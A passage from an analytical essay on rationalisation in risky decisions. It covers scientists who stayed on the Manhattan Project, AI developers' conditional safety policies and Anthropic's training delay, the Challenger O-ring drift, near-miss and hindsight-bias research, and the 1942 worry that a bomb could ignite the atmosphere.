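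Rotblat asked why others had stayed. The most common reason, he wrote, was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right and would debate the bomb's use only after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide what to do with it.

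Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos before he investigated the Challenger accident, later gave a different explanation. He had joined because of the German threat, but when Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider. He blamed himself for forgetting why he had started.

For Rotblat the answer to Test A is no, because he left the project when his reason for working on it no longer held. For the scientists who stayed out of curiosity or ambition the answer is probably yes, but that only suggests rationalisation and doesn't prove it. Feynman, for example, may have sincerely feared a German bomb in 1943 and then stopped thinking about it, in which case he had no later justification for bias to distort.

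The argument about Japan is more difficult. A new reason that appears just as the old one fails looks suspicious, but the war in the Pacific was real, and an invasion of Japan could have killed huge numbers of people. The reason was also not entirely new, since in May 1943 the project's Military Policy Committee had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. Some leaders therefore had a purpose that didn't depend on Germany, even if many of the scientists didn't know it. Test A can't establish whether that purpose justified the bombings.

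### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies have written the replaceability argument into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

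The third condition rightly concerns the risk that OpenAI itself would add, but Glover's bandits could have met it. If ten developers each relax their safeguards and add a risk too small to be meaningful, the total added risk may still be large. The fourth condition keeps OpenAI's standard above its careless rival's, but lets it fall whenever the rival's does. OpenAI would also judge whether it had met the conditions, although its promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders object.

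In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its models if it couldn't be certain they would be safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes this argument from a worse rival in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

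The policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

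In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes its first reaction to these changes as rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive after a closer look, since the new policy also requires public risk reports and safety plans. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, which would make Anthropic's forecast about its rivals partly self-fulfilling.

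In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that Anthropic had more or less given up on hard barriers to releasing models. But he credited it with breaking its commitments openly, which he considered more honest than breaking them silently or rewriting the policy just before a release.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

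He called six weeks substantial, arguing that only a few months usually separate the top American companies from one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that their model estimated a median postponement of only two to three days, which they thought was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

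The small effect of the training delay is poor evidence about other kinds of restraint. The same forecasters expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. They estimated that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the training delay, but it recurs with every model and slows the research itself.

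Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Its author still believes the company moved the date, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

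### The companies' case and their critics'

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster whoever builds it. He argues that careful developers can make the risk much smaller and pull others along in a "Race to the Top". When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits to a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

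This argument is stronger than "someone else will" because it explains how one company's conduct could reduce the risk its rivals pose. But it also counts against the claim that restraint changes nothing. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, they might copy a pause too.

Events in 2026 provide some evidence that rivals don't always press ahead. After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO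 announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. However, expressing support for an essay is easy, and halting a rollout is a much smaller step than halting development.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to lead on safety makes others race too, which is not worthwhile if its own standards are still far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any AI company can restrain the industry, because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. He observes that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. The sale raised $81 billion in November, 11 days before Amodei announced the training delay.

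Karpf gives a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully but doesn't refute it. The AI Futures Project disagrees more directly. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The project's forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. They therefore accept a form of the replaceability argument, but only after somebody has tried to change what the rival does.

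If Anyone Builds It suggests that AI researchers brought up China as a rival only after the work had begun. They now say that China will build the technology if they don't, the site argues, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". That would mean the answer to Test A is yes, since the work came before the reason. But the replaceability argument was there from the beginning, with Google as the rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that year, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. People who replace Google with China may be protecting a conclusion they already had, or they may have noticed that Chinese AI is far better than it was in 2015.

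Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing AI development: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on a rival, so he might well oppose a pause even if China agreed to one. That alone wouldn't make him a rationaliser, since he would still have the other two reasons. But Zvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his case for continuing rests on what China would do, which negotiators could try to change. Otherwise, it rests on his confidence that companies can build AI safely, and Zvi finds no explanation for that confidence in the essay.

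## Normalisation of deviance: when past survival becomes the standard

Companies that trust themselves with a dangerous technology can often point to years in which nothing terrible happened. That record is evidence about p, sometimes the best available, but it becomes dangerous when people stop checking it against their safety standard and start using it as the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal after repeatedly surviving it.

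Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan had wanted to study an organisation that broke its own rules, and the official report on the accident seemed to describe one. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was surprised to find from the original documents that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding on launches and had followed it consistently.

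### Five steps from danger signal to launch

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. Under the original design, the gas was never supposed to damage the rings, so any burn was a deviation from that design.

In Vaughan's account, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, went through the same five steps again and again. Early 1984 is a typical example:

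1. *Danger signal.* After the tenth shuttle flight, in February, engineers found that gas had burned rings in two joints.
2. *Official recognition.* NASA recorded the damage as a problem that the engineers had to explain.
3. *Review.* Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.09 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held.
4. *Acceptance.* Managers agreed that burns of this kind were no obstacle to flying.
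5. *Launch.* The next shuttle flew in April and came back safely.

Before the shuttle first flew, no damage to an O-ring was acceptable. By April 1984, up to 0.09 inches was acceptable, and engineers would judge the next burn damage against that limit. The table shows the main rounds of this cycle.

| Date | What engineers found | Why NASA accepted it | What then counted as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
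| 1977 | In a pressure test, a joint opened slightly instead of tightening | The second ring would seal if the first did not | A joint that moves the wrong way |
| November 1981, flight 2 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches off a ring | Engineers blamed holes in the protective putty | An occasional burn with a known cause |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the second ring might not seal | NASA waived its own requirement for a backup | A joint with no dependable backup |
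| February 1984, flight 10 | Burns in two joints | The worst possible burn would still leave enough rubber | Burns of up to 0.09 inches |
| January 1985, flight 15 | Gas had got past the first ring in two joints | Little gas got through, and there was a second ring | Gas reaching the second ring |
| April 1985, flight 17 | At one nozzle, the first ring never sealed and gas burned the second | Engineers blamed a leak test that had missed a badly seated ring | Burns to the backup |

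The first seal ring at that nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum Thiokol had given. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal block on launches because of the seals, then waived it for one flight after another, including Challenger's.

No step in the table is enormous, but the increases compound. If six reviewers in a row each accept a quarter more damage than the one before, the last accepts nearly four times the original limit, although none of them approved more than a modest change.

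Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), explains why the steps seemed reasonable to the people taking them. The shuttle was a new, reusable design, so engineers expected to find something to repair after every flight. Most flights had no booster damage. When damage occurred, the engineers found a local cause and fixed it, and the next few flights had none. She thinks they would have recognised the danger if all the damage had come at once or had followed a clear pattern.

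People outside the booster team had little chance of noticing the drift. Before each launch, reviewers whose only job was to find flaws challenged the engineers' analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers could question only what the engineers showed them. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. The division of labour, the hierarchy and the amount of paperwork keep information with the people who first had it, even when nobody is hiding anything.

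### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be below 30°F by morning. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a gap. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a telephone conference about it.

The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. According to *40 years after Challenger*, from The Public's Radio, Thiokol's executives agreed at first, and the company officially recommended that NASA not launch the next day.

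NASA's managers attacked the engineers' analysis. They found errors in the charts, which the engineers had rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They also pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so Thiokol's own data didn't show that cold was to blame. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

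Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified that on the night before the Challenger launch they had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe. No shuttle had ever flown in such cold, so nobody could have proved that the O-rings would hold or that they would fail. Challenger would have stayed on the ground under the usual rule because nobody could have shown that the launch was safe.

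Thiokol's people in Utah then left the call to talk among themselves. StationLM's *Up First from NPR*, a summary of a radio documentary, names Jerry Mason as the senior vice president who pressed for a decision. He told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to put on his management hat. Lund and the other executives overruled the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching about half an hour after leaving the call.

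By the time of the written recommendation, earlier damage had become the standard for judging safety. The recommendation argued that a ring could survive three times the erosion seen on the flight of January 1985. It also said that the second ring would seal if the first did not, though NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring in 1982.

People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers in Utah still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere expected NASA to call off the launch. Some participants who had useful information kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently or thought it was not their place to speak. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* credits him with bringing the conference to the investigators' attention.

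Many of the engineers said afterwards that they hadn't had the data to convince NASA, but Vaughan points out that they had it and never put it on one chart. The argument that night centred on flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. Two investigators later added the undamaged flights. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had damaged seals between the segments, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA could inspect. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

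Vaughan believes that this chart would have stopped the launch. It might not have, because the chart predicts damage to the seals, and NASA had spent four years coming to accept such damage.

### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times before that night without losing a crew. The table shows how likely that record would be at different failure rates, assuming flights are independent and equally risky.

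| Chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The rates of 1 in 25 and 1 in 100 come from the range safety officer whose estimate NASA disputed. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one (79% against 38%). Someone who began by thinking the rates equally likely should end up 68% confident of the lower one. Someone who began 80% confident of the higher rate should still be 66% confident of it.

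Each safe flight is only weak evidence that the failure rate is low. The chance of surviving one flight is 99% if the rate is 1 in 100 and 96% if it is 1 in 25, so a safe landing raises the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 3%. To be 95% confident from safe flights alone that the rate was below 1 in 25, NASA would have needed 74 in a row, and 299 to show that it was below 1 in 100.

The record was even weaker evidence about the 25th launch, because the earlier flights had launched in warmer weather. Similarly, a driver who has crossed a frozen lake 24 times in January has little evidence that the ice will hold in April.

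Counting only safe returns also discards the damage, which was the most informative part of the record. Suppose, using invented rates, that a good seal never fails but is burned on 5% of flights, while a poor seal fails on 4% and is burned without failing on another 30%. The shuttle's actual record of 24 safe returns is about 2.7 times as likely with the good seal as with the poor one. Including the damage found on seven of the 23 flights that NASA could inspect makes the record nearly 800 times as likely with the poor seal. NASA's managers could honestly say that the shuttle had always come back, but the same flights should have made them more worried.

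Some records of survival do justify confidence. If a type of relief valve has opened correctly 10,000 times, it probably sticks less than once in 3,300 uses, provided that the new plant uses it the same way and the old valves show no unexpected wear. An engineer who cites such a record can name the conditions it covers and will stop relying on it when they change.

### Near misses that reassure

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Many cases of burned O-rings arguably qualify. Experiments suggest that people often find near misses comforting rather than treating them as warnings, so the shuttle's record may have reassured NASA instead of alarming it.

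In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors judged a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for luck.

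In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change decisions. In one, students ran the daily operations of a simulated rover. They had estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged, and their payoffs depended on the results. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

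They could have had a sensible reason, since a run of survivals can justify a lower estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered this and concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. This makes the effect hard to detect in a safety file. A manager might leave the engineers' 2% estimate unchanged in the report and still approve something she would once have refused at that level of risk.

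The same team later studied natural hazards. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue that people mistake good luck for resilience. ASIS's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes one of their experiments, in which about 100 people, many of them MBA students, imagined buying a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to buy flood insurance. One group heard nothing about near misses, a second heard of one in the previous year, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons.

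Three lucky seasons should hardly affect that decision. If floods hit a house one year in ten, it has a 73% chance of staying dry for three years. If they hit one year in 50, the chance is 94%. Three dry years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for the safer house, and the repeated near misses show that storms do reach the area.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared near misses seen as disasters that *did not occur* with those seen as disasters that *almost happened*. The participants had varying levels of expertise, and the settings were evacuation before a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing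 it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged more precautions.

When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes, or that they would have lost their homes if the storm had weakened a day later. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near miss *resilient* when people interpret it the first way and *vulnerable* when they interpret it the second way.

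People who hear about a "vulnerable" near miss, one that clearly almost ended badly, are more careful than those who hear about a "resilient" one, which seems harmless, but apparently no more careful than those who hear nothing. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take precautions about as often as people with no near-miss information. A later hurricane experiment fits this. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss protected themselves less than those who heard nothing or heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. A safety officer who describes a close call vividly may therefore only prevent the drop in precautions that a blander report would have caused.

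In the 2015 experiment, harmless near misses made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their behaviour, but did not change their appetite for risk. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, links the effect of near misses to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such things happen.

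Most of these participants were responding to imaginary situations, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study of problems on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals like efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's significance.

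*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and three co-authors. The review covered 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found consistent evidence of normalisation in every sector, which makes it unlikely that NASA was a special case. But it looked at research that had already applied Vaughan's concept, so it can't show how common the drift is, or how often an organisation drifts for years without an accident.

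### Is this rationalisation?

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster came from a mistake rather than misconduct. She rejects the familiar story that NASA's managers knew the danger and launched anyway to keep to their schedule, which she calls the "amoral calculator" explanation. The official investigation had accused managers of breaking rules about reporting safety concerns, but when she compared their actions with NASA's written procedures, she found that they had complied. Calculated wrongdoing may also be less common elsewhere than people assume. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed costs against benefits.

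Others put more emphasis on the schedule. Congress had approved the shuttle partly because NASA promised that frequent flights carrying commercial satellites would help pay for it. Columbia Magazine describes Thiokol's managers as overruling their engineers under pressure from NASA, and Barkett and colleagues think the pressure to launch had gradually reversed the burden of proof. Vaughan thinks pressure influenced engineers and managers alike before they began to reason, by affecting which options they considered. Stopping flights for months of tests, for example, hardly seemed possible.

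Her evidence counts strongly against lying but much less against rationalisation, because a rationaliser sincerely believes his conclusion and can follow every rule. If a wish to stay on schedule affects people's judgement without their noticing, it is close to what Schwitzgebel and Ellis mean by a distorting factor.

Test A is whether NASA would have kept flying without the justification it gave. The table of O-ring problems suggests that it would. In 1977 NASA accepted the joint because it had a second ring. Tests undermined that reason in 1982, but NASA kept flying under a waiver, and by 1985 it was citing the second ring again. However, a team learning about a new machine also replaces its explanations as it goes along, and many of NASA's came with real tests and repairs. NASA was also willing to delay a launch. It had called off Challenger's on 27 January because of a faulty hatch and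 strong winds.

Lund's change of mind is about as close as real life comes to a trial of Test B. Early in the evening he found the case for launching insufficient, but he reversed that judgement half an hour after leaving the call, with no new measurements, after a superior had told him to think like a manager. This suggests that the answer to Test B is yes, but doesn't prove it. NASA's criticisms of the charts were partly correct and may have persuaded him. He may also have given in without believing that the launch was safe, which would be neither rationalisation nor an honest mistake.

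The engineers, by contrast, wanted to delay, so a wish to launch can't explain what they believed. Yet Vaughan writes that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The Public's Radio reports that the engineer Bob Ebeling was frantic the next morning and said everyone was going to die. People recalled these expectations after the explosion, so hindsight could have changed their memories. If Vaughan is right, though, even the people who argued against launching had come to see burned seals as survivable.

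So the drift can continue without someone rationalising it at every step. A new engineer who joined the booster team in 1985 would have found a file of approved analyses, each with its supporting tests and signatures. He could have applied them faithfully, with no preference about the schedule, and passed both tests. Vaughan similarly argues that people need the excuses Sykes and Matza describe only for conduct they think is wrong, and many people in such organisations may never think of their conduct that way.

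Asking each person about their motives may turn up nothing, so a critic should compare the latest approval with the original standard rather than with the previous approval. In the O-ring record, that comparison would have exposed the drift within minutes.

### Drift at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same drift, however capable their systems become. They study Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, they could not work out what was happening in the reactor, because the instruments were confusing and their training had not covered that combination of faults. The paper draws four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research.

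| Mechanism | How it works | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work looks like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case | Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success | People take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | An uneventful release seems to confirm both the model and the tests it passed |
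| Structural secrecy | Hierarchy and division of labour keep warnings from the people who decide | Safety teams' concerns may not reach or influence decisions about releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The companies clearly face the first and last of these conditions. It is harder to show that their standards have slipped. NASA's design specified that gas should not burn the rings, so anyone could measure the departure. AI developers have no comparable standard, apart from policies that they wrote themselves a few years ago and keep revising. Barkett and colleagues see the lack of a standard as a greater danger, because practices that would look deviant in a mature industry become the norm. But it also means that critics can't easily tell whether a standard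 is being weakened or is still being developed.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of normalisation at AI companies, because the full evidence appears only after a disaster. Their three cases all ended badly, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who have left the companies, several of whom describe standards eroding as one release after another caused no visible harm. They accept that these departures, like the policy revisions, are also consistent with organisations honestly learning under difficult conditions.

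To show normalisation, one would need a series of alerts, each easier to dismiss because the earlier ones had come to nothing. A single bad decision, such as OpenAI's choice to let its hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026, isn't enough.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from drift. Researchers would go through successive versions of companies' safety policies, record whether each change made them stricter or looser, and compare the dates with other events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if they are drifting, the policies should loosen over time and changes should follow competitors' moves. The policies are already published, so researchers could begin now.

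Competition was part of the reason OpenAI added a clause on less careful rivals in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training. But after incidents involving their own models, OpenAI made its rule for severe alerts stricter and Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk. These four well-known examples are not a fair sample, but they suggest that a company can learn from incidents and let its standards drift at the same time.

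Dates alone won't settle many cases, because so much happens in AI. If important safety findings and rivals' releases each arrive at random, about once a month, there is a 40% chance of at least one of each in the 30 days before any policy change. Researchers would also need to examine the reasons companies give. A developer that learns that a danger is smaller than it feared should relax its precautions. But if it does so a week after a rival's release and cites a finding it has had for a year, the finding is probably not the reason.

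## When the charge of rationalisation is mistaken

Suspicious timing can also make an honest developer look guilty. People who accuse a decision-maker of rationalising usually know how the decision turned out, and most of the decisions they have studied turned out badly. They may assume that exposing a motive refutes an argument, and they may have their own motives for making the accusation.

### Knowing how it turned out

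*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chance of each of four possible outcomes without knowing the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened, then asked them for the same estimates.

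In one version, students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. In the same way, an engineer's worried memo that was one of hundreds before an accident can seem more important afterwards.

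Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but this hardly helped, and the difference was still 9.2 points. He concluded that it was unfair to harshly criticise people for mistakes in a fallible system without admitting that the system was fallible and trying to improve it.

By 2012 hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers, according to Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012). Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, however, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, a 2021 study of 890 people, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 after combining all the comparisons. The two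 failed replications report their results in almost the same words, so they may share data. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias on a choice much like deciding whether to permit a known danger. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter bridge operator, who could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. Based on expected losses, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Of the Stanford students who heard the evidence before any flood, 24% wanted to hire an operator. Others heard much the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one.

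Half of the jurors were also warned about hindsight and asked to imagine other outcomes, but they blamed the city as often as the other jurors did. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students who decided beforehand may have been the ones who were mistaken, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. Either way, most jurors blamed the city for a choice that three-quarters of the people in its position had made.

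*Outcome bias* can occur even when everybody agrees on the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Without surgery he could expect to live to 65, in pain. Surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision 0.85 on average if he survived and −0.05 if he died. Yet the doctor had faced the same odds in both versions. On average, the man could expect 13.8 more years with surgery and 10 without it.

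Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too. The sample was only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and it was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

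Baron and Hershey accept that a disaster is still a reasonable first sign of a bad decision if nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. Suppose 80% of approvals are careful and 1% of those lead to an accident, while the other 20% are careless and 5% of those do. After an accident, the chance that the approval was careless rises from 20% to 56%. That is a good reason to hold an inquiry, but the inquiry should clear the decision-maker in the other 44% of cases.

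*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is evidence of how good a decision was. The outcome should matter less once investigators have the file, because they can then read the reasoning behind the decision.

### The decisions nobody investigates

As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. Challenger, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX are so well documented because people died. Hardly anyone writes books about cases in which a manager overruled a worried engineer and was right.

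Suppose engineers object to 2,000 of 10,000 new plants, and managers overrule them every time. Twenty of those 2,000 plants have a serious accident, and so do ten of the other 8,000. No accident follows 99% of the overruled warnings. The warnings are still valuable, because plants that drew an objection are eight times as likely to have an accident. A casebook of the 30 accidents would look damning, because managers overruled a warning in two-thirds of them. But readers couldn't work out either the 99% or the eightfold difference from it, because it leaves out the plants that had no accident.

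A collection of disasters leaves out decisions that ended safely. Some of those decisions were good, while in others managers rationalised and were lucky. People can therefore learn from the collection what rationalisation sounds like, but not how often it happens or how often the same arguments were correct.

### Motives on both sides

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Petrov's wish for approval, for example, doesn't make him wrong about the valve. If a consultant's flattering report lowers an accident estimate from 2% to 0.5% and then turns out to be worthless, the estimate should only go back to 2%, not rise to 5%.

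A motive can provide some indirect evidence. If a company badly wants approval, has a large budget and knows its plant thoroughly, yet produces only weak arguments that the plant is safe, better arguments may not exist. But a critic has to read the arguments to know that they are weak.

People who warn of danger may also have motives, such as wanting attention, donations or proof that they were right. A regulator also has a personal reason to refuse a medicine, because the victims of a dangerous one can be identified, but nobody can identify the patients who would have been saved by a good one she delayed. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that hastily concluding that others are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, because it provides an excuse to dismiss their views. They also suspect that people find rationalisation harder to spot when they agree with the conclusion.

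Tests A and B therefore apply to objectors as well. Someone who finds a new fault in a plant whenever the company repairs the last one may have decided against the plant before looking at it, or the plant may have many faults.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released could make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

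*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, travelled to discuss the warning with Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, and that they concluded they needed more experiments. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark, usually credited to Compton, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

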